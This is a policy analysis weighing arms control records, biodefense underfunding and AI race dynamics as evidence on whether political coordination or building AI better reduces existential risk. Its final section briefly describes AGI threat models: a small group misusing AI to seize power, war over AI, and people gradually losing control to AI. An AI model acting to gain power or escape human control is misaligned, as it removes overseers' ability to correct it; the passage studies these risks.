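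*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor to the treaty. Those negotiations had not begun by late September, and a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

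The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows only five states to have nuclear weapons and commits them to pursue disarmament. Its members meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked a proposal about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

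These conferences are weaker evidence of failure than they may seem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty remains in force, and its members agreed on arrangements for another review in 2031. But the 2026 draft was getting weaker before it failed. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already dropped a call for the United States and Russia to start work on a successor to New START.

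### Agreements and restraint that lasted

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. At the beginning of 2026 it had about 12,187, according to the Federation of American Scientists' running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). That is a fall of about 83 percent. Treaties account for part of the fall. Each superpower once had around 12,000 warheads pointed at the other, and NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) credits New START with bringing the number down to 1,550. But in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons through matching announcements, without a treaty or inspections. The end of the Cold War had made many of these weapons less useful to both sides.

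According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones, and new warheads may soon outnumber those they dismantle. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, part of the institute's 2026 yearbook, that military stockpiles hold about 9,745 usable warheads, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

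The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons and uses inspectors to check compliance. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. That total covers only declared stockpiles, and Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The convention got rid of very large arsenals but did not end all production or use.

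Nuclear weapons also spread less than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. The NPT was only one cause. American protection made nuclear weapons less necessary for many allies, and Kennedy's estimate may have been too high. Still, most governments that could have built these weapons chose not to.

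Scientists have also shown restraint without any treaty. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not harm them. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating them. Several members of the group had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds after studying the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Some scientists now want a ban or heavy restrictions, as Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*

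The mirror life case is encouraging, but it is an easy one. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away, so they were giving up something that nobody could yet do. They could also keep making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Even so, Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing its creation is proving harder than one might think. A stronger test will come if a laboratory is a year from success and expects fame or profit.

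### What makes an agreement achievable

Five factors help to explain why some of these efforts succeeded and others did not.

The more states that must accept a text, the more likely it is that one will refuse. The final document of the 2026 NPT conference needed the approval of all 130 states attending. If each state had a 99 percent chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept was 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 percent, compared with 98 percent for two states. Real governments influence one another, so the calculation is only a rough guide. A treaty that states join one by one avoids much of this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, needed only 65 ratifications to take effect.

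States are more willing to disarm if they can catch a rival that cheats. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port. Under New START, the United States and Russia also inspected each other's bases to check what was deployed there, and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons. Biological weapons are much harder to verify, because a state can grow a pathogen in equipment that also makes vaccines and then clean the equipment. Inspections also reveal secrets, which is partly why the United States objected in 2001 to a proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

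**Military value.** States give up a weapon more easily if it is not very useful to them. Chemical weapons had limited value to armies with protective suits and more effective weapons, whereas nuclear powers often think that their survival depends on their warheads. Military value also determines how good verification must be. Suppose that a state would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if its rivals caught it, and that the chance of detection is *d*. Cheating does not pay on average if *dL* > (1 − *d*)*G*, which means that

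*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

A 20 percent chance of detection is enough to deter a state from cheating if its gain from cheating is a quarter of its loss if caught, but the chance must exceed 80 percent if the gain is four times the loss. Detection alone is not enough, because the loss also depends on whether other states punish the cheater.

The US Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. It approved New START by 71 votes to 26, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Presidents withdrew the country from the ABM and INF treaties without a Senate vote, so in practice the United States can leave a treaty more easily than join one.

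Hostility between rivals makes each side more suspicious and makes compromise politically risky. After Russia invaded Ukraine, even a useful agreement with Moscow could look like a reward for aggression. But rivals can still reach agreements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the ABM Treaty while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

The table scores ten cases on these factors, as they stood when states were trying to reach each agreement.

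| Case | Number of parties | Verification | Military value | Domestic approval | Relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Mixed | Mixed | Hindered | Helped | Mixed | Still in force, nine nuclear states |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped | Mixed | Lasted 30 years |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Mixed | Hindered | Helped | Helped | Mixed | Still in force, Soviet Union cheated |
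| INF Treaty, 1987 | Helped | Helped | Mixed | Helped | Helped | Removed its class of missiles, ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Mixed | Mixed | Helped | Mixed | Helped | All declared stocks destroyed |
| Biological verification protocol, 2001 | Hindered | Hindered | Helped | Hindered | Mixed | Collapsed |
| New START, 2010 | Helped | Helped | Mixed | Mixed | Helped | Expired in 2026 |
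| Successor to New START, 2026 | Hindered | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Hindered | No negotiations |
| NPT final document, 2026 | Hindered | Not needed | Not at issue | Not needed | Hindered | No agreement |
| Restraint on mirror life | Mixed | Mixed | Helped | Untested | Mixed | Holding so far |

None of the agreements that states reached had every factor in its favor, but none had more than one clearly against it. Each of the three failures had at least two clearly against it. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are only ten cases and the scores are rough judgments made with the results already known.

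Comparing New START with its missing successor is more informative. The warheads are much the same, and both sides know how to count them. But relations are much worse, and each side now wants the other's partners included. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the United States wants China in the next treaty, while Russia wants Britain and France. The poor relations and these demands are soft constraints in Lawford-Smith's sense, and they could change even if the weapons stayed the same.

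### From "has failed" to "cannot succeed"

A forecast based on past failures depends heavily on which cases we count, as the NPT review conferences show. A common rule of thumb, used when we have little other information, estimates the chance of success next time as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). The three latest conferences all failed, so counting only those gives 20 percent. But there have been eleven conferences since 1975. Four produced an agreed final document, and the 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely, which was arguably a greater achievement. Counting these five successes in eleven attempts gives 6/13, or about 46 percent.

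Agreeing on a final document is a minor achievement compared with the political program in the worked example, so neither figure can be used there directly. But the gap between them is wide enough that it could decide a comparison in which politics alone needs a 35 percent chance of success to be better than building AI. In the longer record, the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 all failed, and the next one succeeded each time. But three failures in a row had never happened before, so the recent cases may deserve more weight.

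Selection effects distort the record in both directions. Diplomats seldom begin formal negotiations on treaties that look hopeless, so the success rate of negotiated treaties makes arms control look easier than it is. But a treaty's collapse gets far more attention than continued compliance, which makes arms control look harder. People who cite the end of New START rarely mention the 1959 treaty that keeps military bases out of Antarctica or the 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Weapons that countries did not build because of an agreement are even harder to count.

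Many of the supposed failures are agreements that worked for years and later ended. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, and leaving the treaty did not bring them back. New START lasted fifteen years. States reached both agreements and carried them out, so both were clearly feasible for a time, though their endings count against the idea that such agreements are permanent.

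How much this matters depends on how long the protection has to last. A fifteen-year treaty would outlast the ten-year wait in the worked example. Ninety years of protection would be much harder to maintain, because it would take six such treaties in a row, and so five successful replacements. If each replacement had a 70 percent chance of success, the chance of an unbroken series would be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. A gap between treaties need not lead to war, but a defender of the AI route could reasonably say that the political route requires governments to succeed repeatedly.

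### Smaller measures

Defenders of the AI route often judge arms control by its most ambitious goal, the abolition of nuclear weapons. No nuclear power is close to giving up its arsenal. All nine nuclear states would have to agree, and a few hidden warheads would be worth much more if nobody else had any. By the formula above, inspectors would therefore need a very high chance of finding them.

Much smaller measures can still reduce the danger of war by accident or misunderstanding. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed in 1988 to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. These measures are easier to agree on because neither side gives up any weapons and each wants the other to have accurate information. Countries can also agree on them when relations are bad. In November 2024, when the United States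 and China were at odds over trade and Taiwan, their presidents agreed that humans rather than AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On the day New START expired, the United States and Russia agreed to restore high-level military contacts that had lapsed in 2021.

A government can take some steps without any agreement. SIPRI estimates that about 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. A nuclear power could take some of its own missiles off alert or require more checks before a launch. It might refuse because it fears a surprise attack, but it could not cite the lack of an agreement as the reason.

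Such measures would leave thousands of warheads in place, so they might lower existential risk much less than disarmament would, but they are more likely to succeed. Someone who rules out arms control because disarmament is unlikely makes the mistake Southwood describes of considering only one version of the policy.

### Relations between the great powers today

The pessimist's best reply is that earlier arms control succeeded under different conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar arsenals, so equal limits seemed fair to both, and many of the largest cuts came as the Cold War was ending. Today Russia is fighting in Ukraine, and China is expanding its arsenal. Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026) puts China's goal at 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with around 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. A Chinese spokesman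 quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* said that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was "neither fair nor reasonable."

Three-way limits are also harder to design. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, because it might have to deter both at once, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States. No set of numbers can satisfy both demands if China has any warheads. One of the governments would have to change what it wants, or they would have to limit something other than total warheads.

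This reply is persuasive about a treaty that would cut all three arsenals in the next few years. The events of 2026 support the reply, since even a summit of the three leaders did not lead to negotiations. A forecaster should give such a treaty a low chance, and what Reagan and Gorbachev achieved should not raise that estimate much.

The reply is weaker against more limited agreements. Putin's offer to keep the New START limits for another year needed only American agreement, and Trump had spoken well of it. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Fox News that speeding up an arms race was not in Russia's interest while the war in Ukraine occupied its industry. Hostile states can therefore have practical reasons to accept limits. The extension would have lasted only a year and would not have restored inspections, but it failed even though both leaders were at least open to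 it. The American Conservative suggests that Trump's advisers may have feared the appearance of normal relations with Moscow during the war. If so, the obstacle might disappear when the war ends.

Great-power hostility is also a less serious obstacle to protection against engineered pandemics than to nuclear disarmament. A small group planning to release a pathogen would not be party to any treaty, so countries would still need biodefense even with a strong Biological Weapons Convention. They can build that defense without a rival's agreement.

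## What chronic underfunding of biodefense shows

Governments can fund biodefense without any rival's agreement, so the obstacles that block arms control treaties cannot explain why they spend so little on it. Defenders of the AI route can cite this neglect as evidence against the political route. If governments neglect protection they could buy, it seems naive to expect anything harder from them. Whether this argument works depends on why they neglect biodefense, since some causes would be much easier to remove than others.

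### The gap between need and spending

In *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that preparing the world for pandemics would cost $31.1 billion a year. They thought international donors would have to provide at least $10.5 billion a year more than expected, including $7 billion for poorer countries' own health systems. An expert panel advising the G20 had asked for $15 billion a year.

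These figures are rough. Other estimates of the total range from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year, depending on the countries and activities included. Chawla and Schmunis (2024), in *Estimating country-level spending on pandemic preparedness*, add that most poorer countries do not know how much they already spend. But every plausible estimate of the gap is far larger than the money donors have provided to close it.

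The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, which is hosted by the World Bank and gives grants to poorer countries. It began in 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. By March 2026, the Pandemic Fund (2026) reported, 28 countries and philanthropies had committed nearly $3 billion, and applicants had asked for more than six times what was available. The funding gap of $10.5 billion a year has added up to about $35 billion since the launch, so the commitments would cover less than a tenth of it. The fund also says that its $1.4 billion in grants helped mobilize another $10.1 billion from recipient countries and international partners. Even if all of that was new money, the total would be a third of the gap.

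The fund also depends heavily on one donor. Reuters' *Pandemic Fund by World Bank draws over $700 million from US, Germany* (2024) reported an American pledge of $667 million towards a goal of $2 billion. A year later, pledges had reached only $1 billion, and the Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) warned that the fund might not be viable if the American money did not arrive.

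Rich countries underspend at home too. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and not much more in the following years. In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group led by former American officials, proposed a program costing about $10 billion a year for a decade. President Biden's 2023 budget adopted many of its recommendations and requested $88.2 billion over five years, but Congress provided only about $2 billion in new spending through the PREVENT Pandemics Act. An earlier bill had included another $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but Congress removed that money before passing the bill.

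Governments can also cancel programs they have already funded. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Developers can quickly redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus, which made them valuable to Operation Warp Speed, the American program that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. The department argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. This supports the pessimist, because the department did not cite a shortage of money.

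International rules have also moved slowly. WHO's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the products developed from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they missed their first deadline. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive vaccines developed from the samples they share. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make such a guarantee hard to enforce.

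Delegates moved closer in September 2026 but did not reach consensus, and some saw no reason to rush (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, they aimed to submit the annex to WHO's assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). This part of biodefense does resemble arms control, because each side can withhold what the other wants, but national stockpiles and vaccine research can go ahead without the annex.

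### Voters and preparedness

A common explanation for the neglect is that voters do not reward preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

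Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one additional vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. On average, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief, about sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

Yet preparedness was very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. Later savings are smaller because flood defenses wear out, and they are worth less today because money can earn interest. Allowing 6 percent a year for wear and 4 percent for interest, which come to 26 and 17 percent over four years, the total saving per dollar is

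$7.37 / (1.26 × 1.17 − 1),

or a little over $15. This is an average. The next project would probably save less, because governments tend to carry out the most urgent ones first.

Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behavior. A president might lose credit for a project finished under a successor, but projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either. Larger projects, which voters might have been more likely to notice, also won none. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals and ignored relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Biodefense mostly serves shared needs. Giving every household a good respirator might be more popular than filling a warehouse with them, but Healy and Malhotra could not test this because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

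*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) suggests that the public is much less shortsighted. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent prioritized disaster prevention over relief, and 20 percent did the reverse. The preference for prevention held up against opposing arguments, and majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government shared it. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, also found strong support. People give up nothing by favoring prevention in a survey, but real ballot measures on disaster prevention have passed about as often as other ballot measures.

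Both studies could be right, because a survey describes prevention to people before asking for their opinion, while a voter may never hear that the government has strengthened a levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that politicians get little credit for prevention because the news covers relief much more. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

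Whether voters reject biodefense or just don't notice it matters for the necessity argument. If they rejected it, its supporters would have to change what voters want, but if they would approve of it once they noticed, supporters could get further by publicizing it and showing politicians the polls. In the late 1990s an American program called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favorable in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the communities could explain this, but the result suggests that officials can make preparedness visible enough to win votes.

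### Shared benefits and distant dangers

Biodefense is also partly a global public good. A country that stops an outbreak protects other countries without being paid for it, so each government has an incentive to let others do the work. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, the benefit to Americans is worth about $646 billion. The United States would therefore lose by paying for the measure alone, but a group of countries could gain by sharing the cost.

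This helps explain why the Pandemic Fund is short of money. It explains less well why a large, rich country would neglect biodefense, because such a country would receive enough of the benefit to justify funding many cheaper measures on its own.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers a more theoretical explanation, arguing that the risk of extinction makes societies more impatient. A future benefit is worth less if nobody may be alive to enjoy it, so a greater danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. The logic is sound, but the effect seems small at the levels of risk in the earlier worked example. A 10 percent risk of extinction, spread evenly over a century, lowers the expected value of a benefit ten years away by only about 1 percent. Discounting at 7 percent a year, a rate that American agencies sometimes use, cuts that value by about half.

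Successful prevention is also hard to see. If a vaccine program stops an outbreak early, no one can observe how many people would otherwise have died. A failed program or a stockpile that expires unused is easy to notice.

### Money that comes and goes

A crisis draws attention to biological threats only for a while. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Congress responded with large increases in biodefense spending, and in 2004 it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional weapons. But the main federal grant that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from more than $900 million a year in the early 2000s to less than $700 million by 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

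Similarly, the US government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. Chawla and Schmunis see the funding discussions after Covid-19 as a repeat of the burst of initiatives that followed the 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

Public concern can fade even among people who have lived through a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, so comparing them may overstate the fall. But Healy and Malhotra also found earlier examples. After a hurricane in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's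 levees and planned to finish in 1978, but it had not finished when Katrina struck in 2005.

These cycles make protection more expensive and less reliable. If preparedness loses 6 percent of its value each year, as Healy and Malhotra assume, a program that receives no further money loses nearly half its value in ten years. Masks and many medicines expire sooner than that. However, some of what governments buy during a surge lasts. After 2001 the United States helped develop a safer smallpox vaccine because it feared a bioterrorist attack, and in 2022 it used that vaccine against mpox, a related disease.

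Chronic underfunding is a reason to spend the money that arrives during a crisis on things that last, such as buildings with cleaner air or vaccine designs that researchers can adapt later. A defender of the AI route can reply that surveillance needs trained staff every year, so one large payment cannot replace a permanent budget.

### The cost-benefit case

Arguments for biodefense often appeal to the interests of future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more even if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens. They propose a package covering biodefense, nuclear risks and AI safety, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

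The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an average American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. With a US population of 330 million, the package would save 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 180,000, lives in expectation. US agencies assign a dollar value to small reductions in the risk of death, and the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses is $7 million per life saved. At that figure, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

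The result depends most on how much the package is assumed to lower the risk, which Shulman and Thornley judged rather than measured. On these cautious figures, the package pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit several times the cost. But the estimate covers nuclear war and AI as well as pandemics, so it does not show how much biodefense achieves alone.

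They therefore add a calculation that doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented disasters. According to one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the yearly risk is 1 percent, and cutting it by a fifth is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package cost about $30 billion a year, so they would not be worth their cost on this calculation if they cut the risk by only a tenth, which is worth $16 billion. But the calculation leaves out worse pandemics, and the cheaper measures could pass even if the whole list did not.

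One objection is that experts have made good arguments for biodefense for decades with little effect on budgets. Shulman and Thornley accept that people find it hard to imagine a global catastrophe, and that an individual who campaigns against one bears much of the burden but gets only a small share of the benefit. Politicians also have little incentive to act. Shulman and Thornley reply that altruistic people can still do this work and draw more public attention to the subject, and that these people "have a good chance of succeeding."

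They give little direct evidence for this optimism. They point out that cost-benefit analysis is already routine in Washington, but the presidential orders they cite require it for major regulations, and Congress can ignore it when setting a budget. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues give better grounds for hope, because they suggest that many voters already agree. The long record of failure is a reason to doubt that another expert report will be enough, but it is weaker evidence against a campaign that gets voters' attention.

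### Measures that need no treaty

The record so far shows that governments are unlikely to pay for a complete biodefense program soon. It doesn't rule out funding for parts of one, since biodefense consists of separate measures that different people could provide.

Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater is a way to look for anything that is spreading quickly, including an engineered virus that nobody has seen before. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a system covering the United States would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Much smaller networks are possible, and cities could join one by one.

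Respirators protect the wearer against almost any airborne germ, and people can stockpile them before anyone knows what the next disease will be. Supplying 50 million essential workers with reusable ones at, say, $30 each would cost $1.5 billion. Ventilation and filters make indoor air safer, and far-ultraviolet lamps may help further by killing airborne germs with light that barely penetrates human skin. Researchers are still studying the lamps' long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

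Companies that synthesize DNA to order can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Vaccine platforms, such as mRNA, let developers reuse most of a tested design against a new virus, which can save months in an emergency. But even a vaccine designed by AI would need trials and factories that somebody has to pay for.

| Measure | Cost | Who can act without a treaty | Status |
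|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | $18.4 billion, then $10.4 billion a year, for full US coverage | A government, or a city on a smaller scale | Pilots, and routine testing for known pathogens |
| Respirator stockpiles | About $1.5 billion in the example above | Governments, hospitals, employers | Stocks exist, but the American one ran short in 2020 |
| Ventilation and far-ultraviolet light | Varies by building, no settled national estimate | Building owners | Equipment on sale, little dedicated public money |
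| DNA-synthesis screening | Low compared with the other measures | Companies, and governments within their borders | Many large companies screen voluntarily, rules are patchy |
| Vaccine platforms | Part of the $88.2 billion US request | Governments and foundations | In use, but the US canceled mRNA projects in 2025 |

Of these measures, screening most needs international cooperation, because a buyer refused by one company can try a less careful supplier abroad. The other measures protect people wherever someone installs or buys them. Foundations can also start work that governments later join. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health charity, helped several governments launch a fund for epidemic vaccines in 2017.

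Some of these measures would achieve a lot even if the others were never funded. Shulman and Thornley give an example with a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1 percent. Safer research that halved the first chance would lower the total to 0.5 percent, and wastewater sequencing that halved the second would then lower it to 0.25 percent. A government that funded only one of these measures would therefore get two-thirds of the risk reduction it would get from both.

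A critic of the political route could object that the missing measures may be the ones that matter most against a deliberate attack. Shulman and Thornley say that much of America's biosecurity spending is poorly suited to the most extreme threats. This is a good reason to choose measures carefully, and it weakens any claim that current budgets already provide much protection. But the objection is about what governments buy, which they could change without spending more.

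### The money in AI

Spending on AI shows that societies can raise far larger sums when they want to. According to a 2026 report by the technology news site Tom's Hardware, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centers and other capital projects. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but at that rate the four companies would take about sixteen days to spend $31.1 billion, the amount the world is estimated to need each year for pandemic preparedness.

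So a shortage of wealth does not explain the neglect of biodefense, but that does not mean anyone could redirect money from data centers to biodefense. Companies build data centers because they expect customers to pay for them, whereas most of the benefit from preventing a pandemic goes to people who will never pay the company that prevented it. A government could tax the companies to fund vaccines, but the tax would need support from the same politicians who have neglected biodefense.

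The companies face no such obstacle in spending their own money. One percent of the planned $725 billion would be more than twice what donors have committed to the Pandemic Fund. Shareholders might object to a gift of that size, and a company could not force other firms to screen DNA orders, but it could buy respirators and pay for wastewater sequencing in any city that agreed. An AI company that cites the lack of biodefense as a reason to build risky AI therefore has to explain why it does not fund some biodefense itself.

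## Whether the same coordination failures would make AI unsafe

Critics of the AI route reply that if rivals cannot agree to limit weapons or pay for shared protection, they also cannot agree to the restraint, testing and spending that safe AI needs. If they are right, anyone who expects cooperation to fail should also expect AI to be more dangerous, and the AI route loses some or all of its advantage.

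The reply that the same coordination failures would make AI unsafe depends on how closely failures to coordinate on other risks are connected to failures to coordinate on AI. Two states racing to build AI would suspect each other of cheating, as nuclear rivals do. AI safety, like biodefense, benefits people who do not fund it. But an AI developer has more reason to fund it, since an accident could kill its own staff and ruin its business. The record of arms control is therefore better evidence for the reply than the record of biodefense.

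### What the AI route needs

Some of what the AI route needs is within the power of a single developer or government, and some is not.

| Requirement | Who can achieve it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Research on keeping AI under human control | One developer, though sharing results would help | Safety work takes money and staff away from speed |
| Testing a system and holding it back if it fails | One developer with a large lead, otherwise rivals jointly | A rival may release its system first |
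| Protecting the system from theft | One developer, probably with government help | Hackers working for other states |
| Stopping others from building unsafe AI | Several states jointly | One state outside the agreement may be enough |
| Avoiding a war over AI | Rival states jointly | Fear that the other side will dominate |
| Turning AI's discoveries into protection | One government for vaccines, several for arms agreements | The same neglect and distrust as before |

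Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that protecting against most of its large risks would require several or all developers to adopt safeguards. Even if one developer learned to control its own AGI, a small group could misuse it to seize power, or a rival state could go to war to prevent its completion. Competition could also push companies and governments to hand so many decisions to AI that people gradually lost control. The danger would continue after the first AGI, because later developers would have to avoid the same mistakes.

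A careless developer could also obtain a careful developer's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three, while stopping the best-funded state hackers requires level five.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why developers who all want to avoid disaster might still take large risks. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between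 teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the team also takes an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at

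*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1.

When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the chance to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

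Information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the original settings, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each team learns only its own capability or all capabilities are public. In the public case, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

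These percentages come from assumed values, so they are not forecasts. The model is also pessimistic by design, because the teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. The model therefore supports the critics' premise that AI becomes much less safe if rivals do not cooperate, but it does not show that rivals will fail to cooperate.

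### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether the two sides will cooperate depends partly on what each would gain by racing while the other holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so a hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave for a hare.

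Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same view about a race to AGI. The table gives one side's payoffs, and its last column shows how confident that side must be that its rival will hold back for it to do better by holding back too.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed |
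|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, as racing's supporters see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Stag hunt, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
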